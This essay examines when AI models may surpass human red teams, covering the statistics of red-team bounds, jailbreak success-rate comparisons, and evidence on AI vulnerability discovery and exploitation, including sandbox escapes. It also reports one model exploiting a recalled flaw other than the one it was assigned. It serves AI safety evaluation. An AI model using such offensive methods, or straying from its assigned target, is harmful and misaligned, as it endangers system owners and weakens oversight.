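# Where AI models are likely to out-attack human red teams first

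## What does it mean for human experts to bound what a model can do?

A red team is a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owners, so that they learn its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Its members have mostly been people, though AI models now do some of the work. The official US definition, under *red team* in the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a team that emulates what a potential adversary could do to an organisation and shows the defenders what works.

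*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a military board game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept red for the Soviet side in its Cold War simulations. By the 1970s the US Air Force was using "tiger teams" to attack its own computers. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI developers have made red teaming a routine part of testing language models.

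When a red team gets into a system, it shows that the system had a hole, but the result is harder to interpret when the team fails or rarely gets in. Some safety evaluations have skilled people play a hostile model and use their best result to claim a human-set bound, meaning that the model's attacks would succeed no more often than the best attacks the human red team found.

Doubts about this kind of inference predate language models. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, gave a first-hand account of tiger-team exercises, in all of which the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. One team broke into Multics, the operating system with the best security design Schell had seen. After the manufacturer fixed every flaw the team had reported, the team broke in again through a flaw that the fixes had introduced. Schell thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy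 to break, because the danger would be greater once tiger teams began to fail and someone could plausibly argue from their failure that a computer was secure. He noted that new attackers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could.

### The premises behind the bound

Written out, a human-set bound needs three things to be true of the team:

1. Skill: the team carries out its attacks at least as well as the model would.
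2. Effort: the team works at least as hard on the attack as the model would.
3. Coverage: the team tries every type of attack that the model would try.

If all of these conditions hold, and the human team and the model face the same system on fair terms, then the team could have made any of the model's successful attacks first.

People who call a red team "expert" usually assume that it is skilled. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a similar assumption for human misuse of AI, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think evaluators can probably beat amateurs but may not match a nation state. When human experts are used to bound what a model can do, they must be better at attacking than the model itself. An exercise in which only people attack doesn't measure how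 well the model attacks, so this assumption could become false with a new model release without any change in the red team's results.

Human experts can fail to bound what an equally skilled model can do if the model puts in more effort. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) looked at the instructions that past exercises gave their participants and found that they allowed people between 30 minutes and two weeks. One exercise capped messages at 30 words, and another gave no points to attacks that took more than a set number of turns. A model's effort depends mostly on its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, and anyone with money can raise that budget.

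Coverage is the range of attack types a red team tries, as opposed to how well it carries them out. It matters because a single technique that works is enough to break a target, so a robust target must resist every one. *AutoPI* (2026) makes this point about attacks that plant hostile instructions in a model's input. Some evidence suggests that expert teams leave large gaps. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cybersecurity red teams. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system, analysing it for ordinary vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software, and none of the cybersecurity papers reported exploiting an AI component. These counts cover only what teams wrote up, and practice may be broader, but a real attacker would target whichever part of a system was weakest.

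A model may also produce ideas that no human team would. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models learn from different data than people do, and far more of it, so a language model with genomic data in its training might identify biological threats that experts miss. This makes coverage the hardest premise to check, because a team's list of everything it tried will look complete to people with the same blind spots.

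If experts break a system in 2% of attempts and all the premises hold, the model can succeed in at most 2% of attempts. If any premise fails, the 2% figure is still correct, but it is only a lower bound. It proves that attacks with a 2% success rate exist, so an attacker at least as good as the team can expect to succeed at least 2% of the time.

Tests have already underestimated what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a classic memory error) in a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several. The 5% reflected how hard the first testers had tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives the general rule that a claim that a model cannot do something is only as good as the effort made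 to get the model to do it.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose a red team makes n attempts and every one fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 300 failures put the upper limit at about 1%. Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, provided n was above 30.

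That 1% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes an expert who sends a hundred probes, shaping each one by the response to the last. Together, those probes are a single trial. If a team's 300 attempts came from ten separate campaigns of thirty, then n is 10, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that a fresh campaign would succeed.

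When a team has some successes, the unit of measurement matters just as much. The attack success rate may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of tasks in which at least one attempt does, and the two can differ widely. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid red-teamers attacked a small OpenAI model, refining their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36% of tasks but in only 1.5% of attempts. Against a version with extra training and a monitor on its output, the figures were 7% and 0.2%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a figure can't be interpreted alone, because the quantity it estimates depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, and what resources and information they have.

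A model uses a different mix of attacks than a human team does, so an upper limit based on the team's attempts can be far too low for the model. For example, if the team tries a certain type of attack once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance that 300 attempts never include it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. If a model would use this type half the time and it always works, the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts against a system for which the red team had reported an upper limit of 1%. The team calculated its limit correctly, and its own success rate may be as low as one in 10,000, but the limit doesn't apply to the model's mix of attacks. The team would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of trying the attack even once.

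Kaur argues more generally that a clean test result places no upper limit on harm in real use if all the harmful cases lie in a region that almost never comes up in tests but almost always does in real use. A limit would require something that links the distribution of test cases to that of real use.

The Good-Turing estimator uses the number of types seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software with masses of generated inputs, and got an upper bound on the chance of an undiscovered error, though only within the space that the fuzzer searches. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the estimator so that developers can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. On records of real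 coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%.

The method of Li and colleagues works if test inputs come up as often as they will in real use, or if the ratio between the two frequencies is known and has a fixed maximum. In the example above the ratio is 5,000, because the model uses the attack type half the time and the team uses it once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose evaluators knew that no attack type was more than 5,000 times as common in the model's attempts as in the team's, and that people and model were equally good at each type. To show that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, they would still have to show that the team succeeds less than once in 500,000 attempts. By the 3/n rule, that takes 1.5 million attempts without a success. Evaluators do not normally know the ratio, since working it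 out requires knowing what the model would try.

### How far one result can move belief

Kaur comes at the problem from another side, by asking how much a single evaluation result should change anyone's mind. The set-up has two hypotheses: the rate of harm is at some elevated level, or it is at an acceptable level, which Kaur usually takes to be half as high. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds between the hypotheses by a likelihood ratio. For n roughly independent trials with no harm, that ratio is

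[(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

Kaur calls the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a given testing budget the "evidential ceiling". When harm is rare, a model with elevated risk is almost as likely to refuse a request as one without it, so a feasible number of refusals barely distinguishes the two. For example, a model might refuse all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. If the harm rate is 1% for a model with elevated risk and 0.5% for one without, someone who began at even odds should now put the chance of elevated risk at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result only lowers that chance to 44%.

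The formula also runs backwards, giving the number of clean trials that a chosen shift requires:

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Running 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that a model has the elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. It is unknown whether the worst harms are that rare, and Kaur leaves the question open.

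Kaur audited eight evaluation suites against these limits. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that an unsafe model would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a single harmful output. At 0.1%, none is large enough, and an unsafe model would pass AdvBench 59% of the time. The audit tests only sample sizes. It assumes the same harm rates for every suite, and two of the suites don't measure harmful output at all (one tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, the other is multiple choice). Many prompts in such suites are also variants of one another, so the trials are less independent than the calculation assumes, and an unsafe model's chance of passing is probably higher than these figures.

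Most of this concerns fixed lists of prompts, which skilled red-teamers don't work from. Kaur also considers whole red-team campaigns, which bear more directly on human-set bounds. Here Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probability that a team's campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe and the probability that it succeeds if the system is acceptable. With illustrative values of 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of an unsafe system ninefold, which is more than a thousand prompts could do at a harm rate of one in 1,000. With 90% and 85%, it cuts them by only a third. A good team's failure can therefore be strong evidence if the team would have succeeded had there been something to find. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, and notes that almost no laboratory reports the result.

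A human team will fail to find a weakness that only a model could find, whether or not the weakness exists. Failure is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. However many campaigns the team runs, its failures give no information about whether that weakness exists.

### Where to compare people with models

Whether such weaknesses exist is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of attack. Four domains are natural places to look because each has human experts whose results could serve as the bound: finding vulnerabilities in software, exploiting obscure details of a system, hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and persuading the people who review a model's work. A fifth, attacking other AI models, allows the most direct comparison with human red teams, since researchers can give both the same scenario. *GPT-Red* (2026) took scenarios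 for which human red-teamers had already written attacks, removed those attacks, and had a specialised red-teaming model write new ones. The model's average success rate was well above the humans', though according to a footnote this does not mean it is better than human red-teamers everywhere.

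## What would show that a model has passed a human red team?

A model can do well against human attackers without undermining a human-set bound. Four grades of success are worth separating:

1. Typical expert: the model does as well as the team's median member.
2. Best expert: the model does as well as the team's strongest member.
3. Whole team: the model's results, pooled over all its attempts, beat the team's pooled results.
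4. New attacks: the model finds working attacks that the team would not have thought of.

The bound depends on the team's combined findings. Members usually find different flaws, so a model can match the best of them and still fall short of the team. Matching a typical expert, or even the best one, is therefore only a warning, but it is a serious one because a newer model or a bigger budget may close the gap.

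A model that beats the whole team has passed the red team, and the bound based on the team's results is false. If a new attack exposes a gap in the team's coverage, the bound no longer follows from those results. If the attack also works more often than anything the team found, the bound is false. The model need not be a good attacker on average. It could be worse than the median expert at every familiar attack and still produce an unfamiliar one that always works.

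It is hard to prove that a human red team would not have thought of an attack. If a well-funded team searched the same system for weeks and missed the attack, that is good evidence. An expert's surprise afterwards is weaker evidence.

### What makes a comparison fair

In January 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the two rates estimate be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each rate actually measure its quantity. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, a flaw that adding patients would not fix.

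Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was scored on the best of 392 tries at each request and the second on a single try. A request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. In their own test, they sent a Llama 2 model plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, counted the best of 50 tries, and got 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier survey of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

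If evaluators compare a model's best of 392 attempts with one attempt by each human, the model could seem to have passed the team only because it had more attempts. They need to compare the model's pooled results with the team's pooled results and state how many attempts each side made.

The model and the human team must also be judged by the same criterion of success, with the same error rates. If α is the true success rate, a judge who catches a share t of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures will report, on average, tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more real successes on the first system and accepts more failures on the second, so the reported rates average 46% and 60%. The same thing can happen when comparing two attackers, for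 example if one sends strange text that provokes garbled replies and the judge mistakes these for successes.

Equal access means the same information, tools and feedback. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a design for measuring how much AI helps people to cause harm, which works well for red teams too. It compares people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. People working alone keep web search and their other ordinary tools, since removing these would make them look weaker than they are. The AI-alone condition shows whether a mixed team is only passing on the model's output.

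Feedback can matter as much as tools. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmission raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they were not.

Budgets are harder to equalise, because human effort is usually measured in hours and model effort in tokens. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, recommends converting both to a common unit such as dollars and counting every cost, including that of running experiments. Ideally, people and agents should both know their budget and the scoring rule in advance, since someone who expects to have a week works differently from someone who expects to have a day. A token budget alone doesn't limit how long a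 model takes. In one comparison in *AlphaDiana* (2026), an agent used 24.6% fewer output tokens than a model answering directly but took 49.6% longer.

Comparing a model with a human red team at equal cost shows which is the better attacker for the money, but a bound based on the human team's results also has to hold against a model run on a larger budget. Evaluators should therefore report results both at equal cost and at the largest budget they think realistic.

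Small trials will often find no significant difference between the model and the human team, which is not evidence that the team is still ahead. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety work a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and a separate statistical test before anyone claims that two results are equivalent.

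### Ten testers against one model

Suppose ten testers examine a system with one flaw, and each finds it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that the team finds it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A model finds the same flaw with probability 0.02 per run, a fifth of a single tester's chance. Its chance of finding the flaw at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which exceeds the team's chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ when n is greater than ln(0.9¹⁰) / ln(0.98) ≈ 52.2. So the model overtakes the team at 53 runs.

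Fifty-three runs need not cost much. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, a run on one of AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that average, 53 runs would cost $530. The example also shows why matching the best expert is a serious warning, because a model as good as one of these testers would match the whole team in ten runs.

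Independence is a strong assumption, however. Two per cent could be an average over many flaws, some of which the model would never find however often it ran. Keep the average at 2% and the team at 65%, and let the share of flaws within the model's reach vary:

| Flaws within the model's reach | Chance per run on those flaws | Runs needed to overtake the team |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 53 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 67 |
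| 70% | 2.9% | 92 |
| 60% | 3.3% | never |

Testers also share blind spots. If all ten miss the same half of the flaws and each has a 0.2 probability of finding any given flaw in the other half, each tester still finds 10% of all flaws on average, but the team finds only 45%. A model with independent runs would then need 30 runs to overtake the team.

An average success rate cannot distinguish these cases. Similarly, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that when agents succeed less often on longer tasks, differences between the tasks can look like a change in the agent's chances during a task, and only repeated runs can tell the two apart. A red-team comparison therefore requires running the model many times against the same flaw.

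Many short runs also can't always replace a long one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. If every run stops well short of that number, nearly all will fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total cost, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 to 6 on two software benchmarks and a set of research-level mathematics problems. Three of the six models did worse on the mathematics problems when the budget was split. Attacks on software probably resemble the tasks where splitting helped least, since they too involve many steps with tools. For such attacks, the 2% in the example has to be the success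 rate of a full-length run.

Someone also has to check what the runs produce. Suppose each run ends in one report, and an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to dismiss a false one. About 52 of 53 reports will be false, so sorting them costs around $5,200, ten times as much as the runs. AISI and Irregular use "cost per success", which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In this example it is $500 for the runs alone and $5,400 with sorting. An automatic test that caught 95% of the false reports would reduce the $5,400 to about $745. Without such a test, repetition may stop helping. METR cites Brown and colleagues, who found that common methods of picking the right answer from many samples stop improving after several hundred.

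A real attacker may not have to sort anything, because a successful break-in is usually obvious. But on a monitored system, failed attempts can give the attacker away before they have made all 53 tries.

### Where models should pass people first

This arithmetic suggests that three features of an attack should favour models early and one should hold them back. Each feature gives a testable prediction.

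Quick, checkable feedback should help most, because it lets a model discard its own failures so that no one else has to sort through them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) offers some support for this. It found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

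The data from McFadyen and colleagues complicate the HealthBench result. Longer runs added only 0.3 points, yet ten parallel tries raised the success rate by 28 points when one good answer among them was enough. Without feedback, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. So the models seem to have been able to produce good answers but had difficulty recognising them. The prediction for red teaming is that models will pass people later where it is slow or difficult to tell whether an attack has worked. That prediction is wrong if models pass people just as early in those cases.

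Models can repeat attacks easily, so they should do better relative to human red teams as more attempts are allowed. This prediction is wrong if their performance relative to humans is just as good on a single attempt as on hundreds.

Breadth of knowledge should matter when an attack combines facts from different specialisms. Suppose an attack needs two obscure facts, each known to 5% of experts. The chance that at least one member of a ten-person team knows both is about 2.5%, rising to 16% if the members pool their knowledge perfectly. A model that learned both facts in training has them in every run, although it still has to connect them. Models should therefore do better, compared with people, on obscure systems than on ones that every professional knows. If they did equally well compared with people on both, that would be evidence against the importance of breadth.

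Models should pass human red teams last at attacks that need live human subjects, such as persuasion, and sooner at finding software vulnerabilities or attacking other models. Each trial on a person takes up their time, the result is noisy, and someone who has heard one argument is not a fresh subject for the next. This assumes that attackers learn mainly from their own trials. A model that learned persuasion from its training text could pass people much sooner.

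### Long attacks

The same AISI work measured how a model's costs grow with the length of a task. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of the institute's own cyber tasks, researchers plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved the task against the time a skilled person needs. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k roughly between 0.7 and 1.0.

Under the fitted law, doubling the time a task takes a human multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2, so going from a minute to an hour should multiply them by 18 to 60. AISI's illustration is steeper, with thousands of tokens for a minute's task, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Its step from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by about a thousand.

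If the exponent is 1 or less, long attacks don't become disproportionately expensive for models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more tokens because a task is bigger from using more tokens per unit of human work. As long as token use grows in proportion to human time, the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the human cost. But a fixed token limit cuts off the longest attacks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break through.

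The law is limited to tasks that some agent solved, and human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. AISI had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks in its time-horizon work. Success also becomes less likely as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human time on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, while the chance of success fell exponentially.

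People may also make better use of long periods than agents do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an early result from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. A second post by METR (2026) calls the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress the "expenditure horizon".

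Newer agents show the same pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' progress with what independent restarts would achieve. If every attempt is equally likely to be the best, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), so the side with ten times as many attempts wins 10 times out of 11. Four coding agents working on fourteen open-ended problems at first improved faster than this, but by 100 million tokens they were improving more slowly than this. Top human contestants in programming contests of 10 to 14 days kept improving, and each doubling of their time brought a larger gain than the last. In one contest that the researchers recreated, agents running GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 led early but levelled off within three days, and the ten best humans later overtook them.

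Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits to an approach early and then has trouble switching. On one problem, three fresh sessions beat a single long one at the same total cost, by a margin equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons.

These contests don't fit well with the predictions about feedback and repetition. Every submission got an automatic score and retrying was easy, yet the best people still won when they had enough days. Improving a score is different from finding a flaw, but the result suggests that models will outperform human red teams in short exercises well before long ones.

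## Have models passed people at finding software vulnerabilities?

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, and build an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. Flagging suspicious code takes little effort, and a model that does it often enough will sometimes be right. To confirm a flaw, the attacker usually has to make the program misbehave on demand. To build an exploit, the attacker has to control that misbehaviour precisely and get past the defences built into modern software.

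Models have improved at all three, though not equally. None of the main studies gave a human team and a model the same code and budget, so the evidence comparing them is indirect.

### Old code as a natural test

Some of that evidence comes from old software that many people have already examined. The programmers, auditors and bug hunters who read the code were in effect a red team, and a model that finds a zero-day (a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it) has found a flaw they all missed. The model can't be recalling the flaw, because nobody had written about it when the model was trained.

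In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on Mythos Preview, which their employer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. The team looked mainly for memory errors in critical programs, which people audit so often that few easy flaws are left. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily, even writing papers on how to test such software. With no human help after the first request, it also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of certain servers.

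Finding an old flaw is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Any flaw found in audited code is one that earlier reviewers missed, and Schell's tiger teams also found new holes in systems that others had already searched. A flaw's age also doesn't show how hard anyone looked at that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues give much of the credit to scale, since a model can search every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone must have checked them. The model's advantage would then lie more in effort and coverage than in skill. But a bound set by people depends on effort, coverage and skill, so one based on those 27 years of review would have been false whichever of these gave the model its advantage.

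### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. To spread out the search, the researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigned separate agents to separate files, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent judged whether each report was real and important.

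A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so $20,000 is the fairer price. That would pay an expert for five weeks at $100 an hour, but nobody tested what an expert would have found in that time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a clear advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its advance in finding flaws is uncertain. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, its programme for partners, so the organisations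 may simply have searched harder. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

These doubts are about whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models. For human-set bounds they make matters worse, if anything. If cheaper models could already find what human reviewers had missed, then models overtook those reviewers before April 2026. (Recognising a known flaw is easier than searching for an unknown one, so AISLE's result is only weak support for this.)

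Epoch AI also collected the views of companies that used the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability. That would put the model level with the best expert, but not with a whole team. A single overlooked flaw of a familiar kind is enough to break a bound, so the model doesn't need to find a new class of flaw to do it.

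### From a crash to an exploit

For the most quoted result of the April study, Anthropic gave each model five attempts to exploit each of 50 known vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72%, and gained partial control in 29 more. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits.

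Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists three conditions on this result. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines a compromised web page, and other protections. And Anthropic designed and ran the test on its own model. No people took part, so 181 against 2 shows progress between models, not how they compare with human experts. The closest the study comes to a human comparison is a remark that expert penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, said some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

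Results were more mixed with every defence switched on. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to use them to take full control of the machine, succeeding in more than half of its attempts. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. All of these attacks started from an ordinary user's account. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues suspect that models will get past defences that make an attack tedious much sooner than those that present a hard barrier.

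*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), an independent benchmark, supports the claim about exploits. It uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's own sandbox and other standard defences in place. Each model got the source code and the patch that fixed the flaw, so the benchmark tests exploitation rather than discovery. It awards credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and software checks each step.

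Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 of the 41 flaws within three attempts each. None of the eight publicly available models reached it on any flaw in the same set-up, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Most public models could trigger a crash on many of the flaws but could not escape V8's sandbox, which suggests that a model's ability to trigger crashes is a poor predictor of its ability to exploit the flaws behind them.

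Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. Mythos Preview's 123 runs cost about $204 each, or roughly $25,000 in total. That is about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. The bounty shows how highly Google values the work, which is not the same as what the work costs a human expert.

Seunghyun Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, also read the model's attempts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee thought it worked like a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. Two of the attempts went further. In one, the model reproduced a flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for over a year. In the other, it carried out an exploit plan that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

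Two experts thought of this plan but judged it not worth trying, which shows how a red team can think of an attack and still leave it out of its results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's version worked almost every time, whereas the public exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. A bound set by humans would have to allow for attacks that experts consider impractical, since a model may keep working on them until they succeed.

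David Brumley, the benchmark's other author, warned that results on Chrome, for example, might not carry over to web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The flaws were also public, so models may have learned about them in training. Lee and Brumley saw models reuse general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but did not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

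### GPT-6 Astra and new flaws

Memorisation became a bigger problem as scores rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, counting the best of five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from its training. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 matches or beats the earlier Mythos 5 on the company's internal cyber tests.

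To get around the problem, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test, which it can't have memorised.

OpenAI then tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. Its experts monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and built an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit. On the operating system, it found several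 previously unknown flaws and gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which covers finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help.

These two case studies come from the model's developer, and an outside test produced less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, but it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. The browser exploit Irregular describes targeted a set-up with the content sandbox switched off.

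Effort may explain part of the difference. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 64 subordinate agents working in parallel, and no human competitor had the same budget. Irregular's results also show that it is hard to predict which challenges a model will solve. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, yet both models solved a larger share of the "Hard" ones than of the "Medium" ones (39% against 30% for Astra). A red team could similarly misjudge what a model can attack if it assumes the model will struggle with the same targets as people.

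### Unchecked and unfixed

By late May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them. Of those, 1,726 (90.8%) were real. Echo, a software security company, pointed out that the 1,900 were unlikely to be a random sample, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The total of 23,019 is therefore not a reliable count of flaws. But even if every unreviewed candidate were false, the model would still have found 1,726 real flaws that the projects' own developers had not fixed.

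The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. In the April study, expert contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but later results were worse. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws with public identifiers and found that the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating. The contractors were judging bug reports, while the later ratings came partly from maintainers who knew how people use the software. To use one of the flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential.

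By November the argument had moved on to fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by Anthropic, of which only 7,349 appear in its public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
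| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

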